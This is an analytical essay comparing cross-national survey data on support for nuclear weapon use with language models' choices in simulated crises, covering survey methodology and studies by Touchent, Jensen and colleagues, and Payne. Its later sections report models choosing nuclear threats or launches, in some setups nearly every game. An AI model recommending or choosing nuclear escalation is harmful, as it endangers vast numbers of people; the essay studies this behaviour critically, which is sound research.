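Battistelli and Farruggia apply the term "deontologists", meaning people who reject an act on principle whatever its results, only to those who cited morality or law. They made up 18 percent of the group, or about 15 percent of all the Italians surveyed. The rest gave reasons that depend on a nuclear weapon's effects, so their objections could in theory change with the case. For example, someone who objects to harming civilians might accept the use of a small weapon against a warship far out at sea.

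But 18 percent is probably too low, because people who object to harming civilians may be expressing a principle against killing the innocent rather than weighing consequences. Many Americans who chose the ground war over bombing an Iranian city wrote that one must not kill the innocent.

In Italy, as in other countries, people with harsher views on crime were more accepting of nuclear use. Italians who supported the death penalty and would defend themselves with a weapon instead of calling the police were more likely to think nuclear use is sometimes appropriate. Younger Italians were also more likely to think so.

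### Whether polls and experiments measure different things

Battistelli and Farruggia attribute the higher support in experiments to the emotion that a realistic story stirs up. Their explanation relies on a distinction between opinions and attitudes, which they take from research on American soldiers during the Second World War. The researchers knew that soldiers' political opinions had little effect on how they did their jobs, so they studied more practical feelings, such as willingness to fight. In these terms, a poll measures opinions, which are conscious and fairly abstract, while an experiment measures attitudes, which are closer to action.

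Questions about whether nuclear use is morally wrong and questions about whether people would approve of a particular strike measure different things, and the 24-country survey is better evidence for this than the Italian survey. The Italian survey contained no crisis scenario, so it couldn't show whether the people who said "always wrong" would have approved of a strike in one. In the 24-country survey, the same people answered both kinds of question, and many rejected nuclear use in general but approved of it in a particular case. In Italy, at least 62 percent approved of American retaliation for a nuclear attack. If that was still true in 2025, more than four in ten Italians would both call nuclear use always wrong and approve of it in that case.

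Emotion is a less convincing explanation, because a short question describing an enemy attack was enough to produce majorities for a nuclear strike, as in the British and American polls about retaliation. Realistic scenarios also don't always raise support. In Japan, support was far lower in the crisis simulation than in answers to the short question.

The idea that general answers are the rational ones is also doubtful. A person who says that nuclear use is always wrong may be reacting with horror, while a person comparing 20,000 dead soldiers with 100,000 dead civilians is making a calculation. Battistelli and Farruggia don't fully separate attitudes from opinions either. They treat the question about self-defence as measuring an attitude and the one about the death penalty as measuring an opinion, but then combine the answers into a single category.

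Pelopidas and Egeland's idea that different techniques reach different layers of opinion fits the evidence better, because it doesn't require one layer to be emotional and the other rational. Answers to the general question show what principle people endorse, while answers to the scenario question show what they would accept in one case where that principle competes with others.

### Which question to match with a model's answers

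Language models can also endorse one thing in general and choose another in a particular case. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in concrete dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values by how often each one won, then scored the agreement between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

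Agreement depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had to pick one value every time, its two rankings agreed only weakly, at about 0.2. Letting it also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions raised agreement to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences still counted. When the models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and agreement fell to around zero or below.

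Models and people should therefore be compared on the same kind of question, whether that is if nuclear use is ever moral or what to do in a particular crisis. Mixing the two can be badly misleading. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of their answers about escalation, while 35 percent of people in the 24 countries said nuclear use can be moral. This doesn't show that the models are more restrained, because a person who thinks a strike would be justified in one crisis in a hundred would agree that nuclear use can be moral but would choose a strike only one time in a hundred.

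Comparing a model's choices in a crisis with the public's moral views is the opposite mistake, and it makes models look more warlike. Payne reports that Claude and Gemini, playing leaders in a crisis, treated nuclear weapons as legitimate strategic options and usually discussed them in terms of what they would achieve. Payne suggests that AI systems may not share human intuitions about nuclear red lines. That may be true, but the finding that 65 percent of people reject nuclear use on moral grounds is the wrong evidence for it, because many of them approved of a strike when a question described an attack. The fair comparison is with people who have to make decisions in the same crisis.

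Neither a poll respondent nor a model has to live with the results of the strike they approve or reject. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that most studies ask models for their preferences without making them face any consequences, so it has 20 models carry out the tasks they choose. Nobody can do that with a nuclear strike, so the comparison has to use hypothetical choices for both people and models.

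The model and the survey respondents should also have the same answer options. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their escalation prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Indians and Pakistanis who had to choose between two kinds of strike should therefore not be compared with a model that can decline every option.

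## When a difference between countries is real

Surveys can produce different rates of support in two countries whose publics think alike. In 2021, for example, 55.7 percent of Indians approved of an Indian nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory, while 40.1 percent of Americans preferred an American nuclear strike on an Iranian city to continuing a war. Both figures come from Schwartz, who recruited the two samples through the same online company two months apart. Because the attacks and the questions differed, the gap of almost 16 points does not by itself show that Indians are more willing than Americans to use nuclear weapons.

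### Splitting a gap into its parts

Let A(x) be the share of country A's public that supports the strike in scenario x, and B(y) the share of country B's public that supports it in scenario y, where the scenario includes the wording of the final question. Then:

A(x) − B(y) = [A(x) − B(x)] + [B(x) − B(y)]

The first bracket is the country gap, the difference between the two publics' answers to scenario x. The second is the scenario gap, the difference between country B's answers to the two scenarios. The equation always holds because B(x) is added once and subtracted once.

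In Schwartz's case, the missing number B(x) is the share of Americans who approved of an American strike on the terrorist laboratory, 53.8 percent. The country gap is 1.9 points (55.7 minus 53.8), and the scenario gap is 13.7 points (53.8 minus 40.1). Each group had only about 200 people, so the country gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points and is not evidence that Indians and Americans differ.

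The scenario gap can be split again, because Schwartz also asked Americans whether they approved of the strike on the Iranian city, and 53.7 percent did. The American rate moved by 0.1 points when the story changed and by 13.6 points when the question changed from approval to preference, so almost all of the difference between "Indians" and "Americans" comes from the question.

The story made surprisingly little difference, given that the strike on the city would kill 100 times as many civilians. Other details of the stories may have pushed approval in the opposite direction, or approval may not respond much to death tolls, as in the 2015 Iran survey. Either way, two stories that produce the same rate in one country may not do so in another.

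Often nobody has collected the data needed to separate the effect of country from the effect of scenario. About 76 percent of Pakistanis chose a nuclear reply to a small nuclear strike by India, while at most 15 percent of Japanese in the 2018 simulation would support American nuclear use after a North Korean nuclear attack. The gap is at least 61 points, but no one has given either public the other's scenario. The difference in scenario could account for nearly all of the gap, since Japanese answers to the 2018 simulation and to the 2023 poll differ by about as much.

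Some scenarios have no counterpart in another country. Smetana and Onderco asked Russians about a strike to avoid losing Crimea, and probably no territory would mean the same to Americans. The Kashmir experiment comes closer than most to giving both publics the same scenario, since India and Pakistan claim the same land and the researchers only had to swap the countries' names. But Pakistan has weaker conventional forces, so a conventional attack by India may alarm Pakistanis more than a Pakistani one would alarm Indians.

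### When the order reverses

The country gap itself can change with the scenario. These are the shares of Indians and Pakistanis who chose either of the two nuclear replies when they had three options:

| Enemy's first strike | Indians | Pakistanis | Indians minus Pakistanis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 68% | 50% | +18 points |
| Low-yield nuclear | 72% | 76% | −4 points |

Pakistanis who heard about a nuclear strike were 8 points more willing to reply with nuclear weapons than Indians who heard about a conventional one. This difference combines the effects of country and scenario, and it can be split in two ways. After a nuclear strike, Pakistanis were 4 points more willing than Indians, and the other 4 points are the increase among Indians from the conventional scenario to the nuclear one. After a conventional strike, Pakistanis were 18 points less willing than Indians, and the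 increase among Pakistanis from the conventional scenario to the nuclear one was 26 points. Both splits are correct, so there is no single figure here for how much more willing Pakistanis are "in general".

The 18-point Indian lead is too large to be chance, but the 4-point Pakistani lead could be. Roughly 1,390 Indians and 670 Pakistanis had three options and heard about a nuclear strike, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points even before the researchers removed anyone for inattention. It is safer to say that the Indian lead disappears than that Pakistanis overtake Indians.

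The difference between countries also depends on which options respondents are given. When they could choose only between a conventional reply and a small nuclear one, 59.2 percent of Indians and 60.9 percent of Pakistanis chose the nuclear reply. Adding a larger nuclear bomb as a third option raised the share choosing a nuclear reply to about 70 percent of Indians and 63 percent of Pakistanis, averaged over the two kinds of first strike, which turned near equality into an Indian lead.

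By contrast, Dill and colleagues found that the British were consistently the least willing of the four publics they surveyed to support using nuclear weapons. A gap that stays in the same direction when the details of the scenario change is much better evidence of a national difference than a gap measured in a single scenario.

### Who takes part

National samples can differ in ways unrelated to nationality. Suppose that in each of two countries, graduates make up 20 percent of adults, and 30 percent of graduates and 50 percent of everyone else would support a nuclear strike. True support is then 46 percent in both countries. If graduates are 20 percent of the respondents in one country but 70 percent in the other, the surveys will find 46 and 36 percent support.

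Quotas for age and gender do nothing to prevent this error. The 24-country survey used such quotas, and in a few countries it didn't get even the gender balance right. Its researchers defend quota sampling because it costs less than random sampling and includes enough men and older people, who are often scarce in random samples. But education and internet access probably matter more to this error, especially in poorer countries, where the people who take online surveys may be least like the rest of the population.

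Better weighting, which gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, can reduce the problem. YouGov also relies on volunteers from an online panel, but for an American poll in autumn 2025 it adjusted for education, race, past votes and party as well as age and gender. This only works where pollsters know the true size of each group, which is easier to find out in the United States than in most of the 24 countries.

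Two samples of "Indians" can include different kinds of people. Schwartz's sample matched the Indian population only on age, although its party loyalties were fairly close to the country's. Participants in the Kashmir experiment were chosen at random and interviewed by phone in eleven languages and dialects, so they probably included many people who never take online surveys.

An interviewer can also change people's answers. Health researchers in developing countries have found that phone and face-to-face interviews give similar results, but people feel less pressure to sound loyal when asked about illness than when asked about a rival's attack. Suppose talking to an interviewer at the door raised the Pakistani rates by 5 points after both kinds of strike. The true rates would then be 45 and 71 percent, and Indians would lead by 23 points and 1 point. The order would no longer reverse, but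 the Indian lead would still shrink by 22 points, because an error that is the same in both scenarios doesn't affect the change between them.

### Inattention that looks like an opinion

People who don't follow the story still give an answer, and their answers can create a difference between countries. Suppose 20 percent of attentive people in two countries choose the nuclear strike over one alternative, and inattentive people pick between the two at random. If 5 percent of respondents are inattentive in one country and 25 percent in the other, the measured rates will be 21.5 and 27.5 percent.

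Respondents chose between two nuclear replies and one conventional one, so random answers would be nuclear two-thirds of the time, close to the Indian rates of 68 and 72 percent. Random answers also wouldn't change with the enemy's first strike, and the Indian answers hardly changed. Some of the apparent Indian readiness to use nuclear weapons first may therefore come from distracted phone respondents answering at random.

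The answers can't all be noise, though. Indians' choices varied with their hostility towards Pakistanis, and people's explanations matched their choices. About three-quarters of the Indians and Pakistanis who used the word "destroy" had picked the larger bomb.

Researchers try to solve the problem by removing people who fail an attention check, but the timing of the check matters. Schwartz screened people before they read the story, so the groups stayed comparable. The 24-country survey removed people who failed a simple check, finished unrealistically fast or tried to take the survey again, because its researchers doubted the quality of the panels in many countries.

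The Kashmir researchers asked people afterwards which weapon the enemy had used, and based their main estimates on those who remembered correctly. Indians were nearly 20 percent less accurate when Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon than when it had used a conventional one, but Pakistanis were over 45 percent more accurate when India had used a nuclear weapon. The researchers suspect that many Pakistanis expect India to strike with nuclear weapons, while many Indians think of Pakistan as a conventional power.

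If so, among Pakistanis who heard about a conventional strike, the check would have removed not only distracted people but also many of those who most fear India. Those who remained may be unusually calm, so the 50 percent figure could be too low for Pakistanis as a whole, and the 18-point Indian lead too large. The researchers report that their main findings hold when they include everyone, which makes it unlikely that the check produced the whole pattern.

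### Words and answering habits

The Kashmir questionnaire described the smaller weapon in English as a "low-yield, tactical nuclear bomb". The Hindi version translates roughly as "low-blast tactical atomic bombs", but the Urdu as "light-weight or small atomic weapons". The Urdu omits "tactical", which suggests a battlefield, and "light-weight" may sound less destructive than "low-blast".

This could have affected the Pakistani answers in two ways. A "small" weapon may seem more acceptable to use, but being attacked with one may also seem less of a provocation. In a pilot study with 53 Pakistanis, interviewers reported that people understood the weapon to be nuclear, relatively small and perhaps meant for a battlefield. This suggests that the translation conveyed the general meaning, but the pilot was too small to rule out a difference of several points. The translation also does not easily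 explain why Pakistani support rose by 26 points, since the reply options were worded the same after both kinds of strike.

People also use answer scales differently. Some avoid the ends of a scale, and some tend to agree with any statement. These habits, which survey researchers call response styles, can vary between countries.

In the 24-country survey, only people who strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be moral counted as believers in the taboo, so a public that avoids extreme answers would seem to have fewer believers. By that measure, 70 percent of Slovaks and 25 percent of Indians were believers, a gap of 45 points. Counting everyone who disagreed, strongly or not, removes this effect. At least 70 percent of Slovaks disagreed, compared with less than half of Indians, so the gap is still more than 20 points.

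A habit of agreeing with survey statements is harder to rule out. It could help explain why large majorities of Indians approved both of building more nuclear weapons and of a treaty banning them all. But fewer than half approved of American nuclear use after a conventional attack, so they didn't agree with everything. Researchers could check by giving half of the respondents the opposite statement, that nuclear use can never be moral. A habit of agreeing would raise agreement with both versions.

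A similar problem arises in the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected the four publics similarly, but overall support was higher in China. Response styles could have produced the higher support, but they are less likely to explain the similar reactions. Chinese people may well support these weapons more, but the experiment's random assignment doesn't rule out response styles as the reason for the difference between countries.

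### When the survey took place

Surveys in two countries may also be years apart. The equation then needs a third term for the change within one country between the two dates.

That change can be large. Horovitz and Onderco (2023), in *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, report that 85 percent of Germans wanted American nuclear weapons withdrawn from their country in 2016, but by 2022 more than half wanted them to stay, so the share who wanted them gone fell by at least 35 points. Hosting weapons isn't the same as using them, but Onderco, Smetana and Etienne (2023), in *Hawks in the making?*, found that willingness to use them rose too. They surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the rise can't be due to surveying different people.

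Opinion can even shift during a single survey. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports on a survey of Americans with military training that ran from June 9 to 23, 2025, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Over those two weeks, the share who wanted the president to keep sole control over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points. If researchers had surveyed one country in the first week and another in the second, they could have mistaken such a shift for a national difference.

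Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a worldwide trend, because the same event affects countries differently. The invasion of Ukraine made other Europeans more willing to use nuclear weapons, but Russian support stayed about the same, according to Peace Research Center Prague.

Many of the best-known rates predate relevant conflicts. The Kashmir interviews took place in early 2023, two years before India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. The surveys about an imagined war with Iran date from 2015, 2021 and 2024, before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. If the Iran survey were repeated today, Americans would be answering about a country they had actually fought, so a change in the rate could reflect that experience, a change in attitudes to nuclear weapons, or both.

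*Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a paper presented at a conference in June, takes a better approach. It repeated pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 respondents and ran paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Because it reused the old scenarios, differences in the results over time can't be due to changes to the scenarios.

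### Measurement equivalence

People in two countries could understand a question differently even if both samples were perfect and were surveyed on the same day. A question has measurement equivalence, which statisticians usually call measurement invariance, if it measures the same thing in every country and language where it is asked.

They test it with a simple model of how people answer:

answer = starting level + (sensitivity × attitude) + random error

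Suppose people in countries A and B rate their support for nuclear use from 0 to 100. Researchers want to know the attitude behind each answer but can't observe it. The sensitivity is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit, and the starting level is the answer of someone whose attitude is zero. If the average attitude is 2 and the sensitivity is 10 in both countries, but the starting level is 20 in country A and 30 in country B because B's translation is slightly softer, the average answer will be 40 in A and 50 in B, although the two publics have the same average attitude.

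*Measurement Invariance*, a guide to the method, describes the three levels that most researchers test:

| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which attitude | Whether the attitude has the same structure |
| Metric | The sensitivities as well | How strongly the attitude is related to other things |
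| Scalar | The starting levels as well | The average attitude |

To run the test, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude in every country. They first fit a model that lets the sensitivities and starting levels differ between countries, then force them to be equal one set at a time. If the model fits the answers much worse after a step, the countries don't meet that level of comparability.

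Ranking countries by willingness requires scalar equivalence, the strictest level, which researchers often fail to establish. In the example above, the countries have the same sensitivity but different starting levels. If a higher death toll lowered the attitude by one unit in both countries, the average answer in each would fall by 10 points. Researchers could therefore correctly compare the two falls, but not the two averages.

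Most nuclear survey experiments can't be tested this way because they ask only one question about the strike. An average answer of 50 could come from a starting level of 30 and an attitude of 2, or from a starting level of 20 and an attitude of 3. Researchers need several questions to tell these apart.

Fialho (2021), in *Measuring public knowledge on nuclear weapons in the post-Cold War*, did run the test, but on knowledge about nuclear weapons rather than willingness to use them. In 2018, about 6,560 people aged 18 to 50 in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden answered questions such as which countries have nuclear weapons and which cities were bombed in the Second World War. The questions passed at all three levels, and a second survey of 6,227 people in 2019 gave the same result.

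Fialho's work shows that the test is practical across countries and languages, but questions about launching a strike might still fail it. "Hiroshima" is the right answer in every language, whereas the words for "approve" or "morally justified" may be stronger in one language than in another. No comparable test seems to exist for willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Some psychologists think their field now focuses too much on such tests, and that researchers should first decide what belongs to the attitude and what is error. In the Kashmir experiment, if Pakistanis chose the smaller bomb because the Urdu wording made it sound harmless, the difference is measurement error. But if they chose it because they fear a stronger neighbour, that fear is part of Pakistani opinion, and a researcher who adjusted for it would remove a real difference.

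### Which gaps survive

Without a formal test, the best available check is whether the same country shows more support across different stories, questions and samples. A misleading translation or an unusual sample is unlikely to distort several unrelated results in the same way.

| Published difference | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britons are less willing than Americans | Yes | Two experiments, polls on retaliation and the moral question all agree |
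| The French and Americans are about equally willing | Probably | The Libya experiment and the moral question agree |
| Israelis are more willing than Americans | Uncertain | One experiment found a gap and another found similar support |
| Indians are more willing than Pakistanis | Only after a conventional strike | The lead disappears after a nuclear strike |
| Indians are more willing than Americans | Not shown | On the same story, the gap was 1.9 points, well within chance |
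| Pakistanis are more willing than Japanese | Unknown | The two publics have never judged the same scenario |

The Israeli lead is the hardest to judge. Horschig found similar support among Israelis and Americans when people faced a threat to their existence. Dill and colleagues' article also described a threat, so a threat alone can't explain why only one study found a gap, but the difference between their scenarios might. The repeated experiments from 2026 include both countries and could show whether the lead appears again.

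Britons are less supportive of using nuclear weapons than Americans, but the size of the gap varies. It was about 17 points in the polls on nuclear retaliation, but 6 points in the share who strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be moral. Someone who has only an American rate for a scenario therefore can't work out the British rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

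## Language models' nuclear choices by prompt language and by country advised

A language model has no nationality, but researchers have introduced a country into the scenario in two ways. Touchent changed the language of the scenario, while Jensen and colleagues kept it in English and changed the country the model advised. Both changes had large effects on some models, but the results don't match the differences that surveys found between national publics.

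### A board game in four languages

In Touchent's game, Alpha and Beta compete for a resource called oranium. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model made only one decision, in the tenth and last round. By then Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons. The game had three versions. In the losing version, Alpha held 10 percent of the oranium and Beta 55, and Alpha could win only by launching. In the tied version, each side held 30 percent. In the winning version, Alpha held 55 percent and Beta 10, so Alpha had no need to launch.

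The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win. The prompt did not mention civilians, ethics or suffering, so any moral language in an answer came from the model. Touchent wrote the prompt in English and had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models tested, translate it into Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese.

In at least one version, four of the nine models launched less often in Japanese than in English by a margin too large to put down to chance (30 runs for each figure):

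| Model | Losing, English → Japanese | Tied, English → Japanese | Winning, English → Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |

A model with zero launches might still launch in other runs. One that launches in 1 of every 30 runs on average would have no launches in a set of 30 more than a third of the time.

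Most of the evidence for the effect comes from Sonnet, although Touchent describes it as consistent across the Claude family. In the tied and winning versions, the three Claude models launched 52 times in English and 5 times in Japanese. Sonnet made 40 of the English launches and all 5 of the Japanese ones. Opus never launched in English in those versions, so its launch rate could be lower in Japanese only in the losing version, and it was.

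The other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in at least 83 percent of runs in every condition. Touchent infers that language can sway a model only if it already hesitates in English. Hesitating in English isn't enough, however, because in the winning version Gemini Flash 3 launched in 79 percent of English runs and 85 percent of Japanese ones. The game also favours launching so strongly that rates close to 100 percent may hide a small effect of language, for example if Japanese made GPT-5.2 slightly more reluctant.

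Prompting in a language other than English sometimes makes a model less cautious. In the winning version, Gemini Pro's launch rate rose from 53 percent in English to 100 percent in both French and Portuguese. In the tied version, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30 percent of the Portuguese runs.

### Prompt language and reasoning language

A Japanese prompt changes two things at once, because a model usually also writes its analysis in the language of the question. Touchent separated the prompt language, in which the model receives the scenario, from the reasoning language, in which it must write out its analysis. This test used only Claude Sonnet and the winning version, again with 30 runs per condition:

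| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

When the prompt stayed in English, switching the reasoning to Japanese cut the launch rate by 56 points. A poor translation of the scenario cannot explain that fall, since both groups of runs used the same English text. When only the prompt was switched to Japanese, the rate was 13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

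Touchent concludes that the reasoning language drives the effect and the prompt language does not. The evidence supports the first claim well, at least for Sonnet, but the prompt language probably matters too. When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it launched in 11 of 30 runs with the English prompt and in 2 of 30 with the Japanese one. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred tests. This smaller effect could come from the translation, because Opus may have used slightly softer Japanese words than those in the English prompt. Repeating the test with a professional translation would show whether the gap remains.

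The instruction to write out all the analysis also had a large effect. With the same scenario in English, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs without the instruction and 93 percent with it. Touchent suggests that making the model analyse the game in English strengthens its focus on the best strategy. The difference between these two English rates is almost as large as the difference between the English and Japanese reasoning conditions.

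Touchent could also observe only the models' visible analysis. Some models reason in hidden text first, possibly in a different language.

### What the models wrote in Japanese and French

In the winning version, Sonnet used moral language in 80 percent of its Japanese answers and 93 percent of its French ones, compared with 43 percent of its English ones. A typical Japanese answer said there was no reason to accept the "moral cost" of a launch. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral language and 11 of the 17 without it.

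Touchent takes this as a sign that the moral words reflect a different way of reasoning. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers and included "excessive" and "overkill". Calling a launch overkill is nearly the same as rejecting it, so the link between moral words and not launching is partly built into the list. And in one English answer to the losing version, Sonnet described the question as "moral, not strategic" but still launched.

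Touchent favours a cultural explanation. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, meaning roughly "irradiated by the bomb", which combines with ordinary nouns to name the survivors, pianos and streetcars of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. English has no equivalent. A model reasoning in Japanese might therefore draw on text that associates nuclear weapons with their victims. However, the models hardly ever mentioned this history, and the Japanese name for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 written analyses. Touchent argues that the influence works through tone and vocabulary rather than remembered facts, which is possible but hard to test without access to the training text.

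Prompting in Japanese brought Sonnet's launch rate in the winning version down to zero, which fits the Japanese public's especially strong reluctance to support nuclear use in a crisis simulation. But French also brought the rate down to zero, although the French public is about as willing as the American public to support a strike, and the same French prompt made Gemini Pro launch every time. This one match between a language and its public is weak evidence that prompting in a language reveals what its speakers think. Hebrew, Hindi, Urdu and Russian would allow a better check, since researchers have surveyed the relevant publics, but Touchent did not include them.

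The launch rates are also limited as evidence because the prompt called the game an academic simulation and its rules attached no penalty to a launch. In one Japanese run, GPT-5.2 gave the lack of a penalty as one of its reasons for launching. A model that launches here may be acting like a person who wipes out an opponent in a board game. People given the same rules and the same order to win might launch just as often, but nobody has tested this. The lack of human data doesn't affect the comparison between English and Japanese, which uses the same model and game for both.

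### One adviser and nine countries

Jensen and colleagues used real countries in their 76 escalation scenarios, with each of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel, taking a turn as the acting state. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the acting state's nuclear arsenal, and the options run from doing nothing to launching a nuclear first strike. Only the names change, so a difference between countries must come from what the model associates with them. The combinations of countries and wording produced 5,916 escalation prompts, all in English, and each model answered every prompt five times.

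The nuclear-option rate (the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use) depended strongly on the country:

| Acting state | Average of the eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9% | 35% |
| Russia | 17% | 11% | 28% |
| France | 17% | 9% | 27% |
| Britain | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| China | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| India | 11% | 6% | 16% |
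| Israel | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| United States | 10% | 6% | 13% |

GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, chose nuclear options in 13 percent of its answers when advising the United States and 55 percent when advising North Korea. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose them most often when advising North Korea. Claude's highest rate, 16 percent, was for Pakistan.

Changing the country advised affected the models' nuclear choices more than urging them to consider a nuclear strike. Some prompts added that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by 8 points and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The average gap in that rate between advising North Korea and advising the United States was more than 21 points.

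### Advice to a state and the opinions of its citizens

The countries rank differently in the surveys than in the models' choices. Israelis were the most willing of the four publics to use nuclear weapons in the Libya experiment, and about seven in ten Indians chose a nuclear response in the Kashmir experiment. Yet the models chose nuclear options almost as rarely when advising Israel and India as when advising the United States.

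Britain is a better test than Israel, because it is uncertain whether Israelis are more willing than Americans to support nuclear use. The surveys consistently find Britons less willing than Americans, but all eight models chose nuclear options more often when advising Britain than when advising the United States. All eight also chose them more often for Pakistan than for India, although Indians were more willing than Pakistanis after a conventional attack and about equally willing after a nuclear one.

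Part of the mismatch arises because survey respondents judged nuclear strikes, while nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats. A Briton who opposes using a nuclear weapon could still want the government to threaten to use one, in the hope that the threat will end the crisis. No survey has asked the nine publics about threats in these scenarios.

Even when the questions are identical, good advice to a government could differ from what its citizens want, because an adviser has to consider the state's policies and forces. India and China have promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In the smaller test where models could answer "None of the above", a quarter of the answers for China mentioned that promise. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a stronger neighbour, so a nuclear threat from Pakistan would fit its existing policy. The same threat from Israel would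 end decades of silence about its arsenal. The United States has powerful conventional forces and seldom needs a nuclear threat to make an enemy take it seriously. Many Indians surveyed chose nuclear first use, which suggests that citizens may know or care little about these policies and forces when they answer.

An adviser can't ignore public opinion, though. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats backed by automated systems, cites experiments on members of the Israeli parliament. They were more willing to use military force when the public supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. A model advising Israel's leaders should therefore be able to predict what Israelis would accept. It doesn't have to share their view, and sometimes it could help most by explaining why a popular strike would be a disaster.

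The models' differences between countries may not be sensible. The models may have learned what states say about their weapons, which is a poor guide to what those states should do. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if enemies believe the threats. Private discussions, in which officials question whether such threats are credible, rarely become training text. A model could therefore choose threats for North Korea simply because the news often reports its loud nuclear threats.

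Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, since that would require a neutral standard for how each country ought to act. Even without such a standard, researchers could separate the effect of a country's name from that of its circumstances by giving an invented state North Korea's forces, enemies and official policies. If the models still chose nuclear options about 31 percent of the time, those circumstances would explain the rate. If the rate dropped to around 10 percent, the name "North Korea" would be the more likely cause.

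### The same question asked five times

A model's nuclear choices can also change when the question's content stays the same. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options before each run and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the models' answers, so the disagreement between runs reflects both.

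Some of these disagreements are minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But for 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in at least one other. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent.

Two models could each choose nuclear options in 20 percent of their answers but differ in how consistently they answer the same prompt. The first might always choose them in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, while the second has a 20 percent chance of choosing them in every scenario. Over five runs, the first model would never mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt, but the second would do so for about two-thirds of prompts (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.67).

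DeepSeek falls between these two extremes, with a nuclear-option rate of 20 percent and mixed answers to 42 percent of prompts. About 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts where another run gave a non-nuclear answer, so an official who received a nuclear recommendation from DeepSeek would often have received a non-nuclear one by asking again. A more consistent model was not necessarily more restrained. Gemini's answers were much steadier than DeepSeek's, but it chose actual nuclear use in 1.9 percent of them, the highest rate of any model.

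People may also change their answers when asked the same question again. The nuclear surveys usually record one answer per person to each version of a question, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether a public would be more consistent than these models. For now, only an average over many runs of a model can be compared with a national percentage.

### Why nuclear use in 20 of 21 games is not a survey rate

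The highest and best-known figure comes from Payne, whose three models used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 simulated crises, or 95 percent. A second 95 percent figure, also reported in headlines, is the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne's 20 of 21 is not comparable to the 56 percent of Americans who preferred a nuclear strike in the 2015 Iran survey, because it is a share of simulated crises rather than of people surveyed.

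A survey respondent makes one choice about the strike. Each of Payne's games had two players and lasted almost 16 turns on average, which gave about 32 opportunities for someone to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose that every choice had a 9 percent chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others. The share of games with at least one nuclear strike would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.09)³² ≈ 0.95

The models' actual choices weren't independent, since each side reacted to the other, but the calculation shows how a modest rate per choice can produce nuclear use in nearly every game. The paper's counts suggest that the rate was modest. Payne reports 28 choices at or above the level of nuclear use before a game's last turn. Even if both players had also made such a choice on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11 percent.

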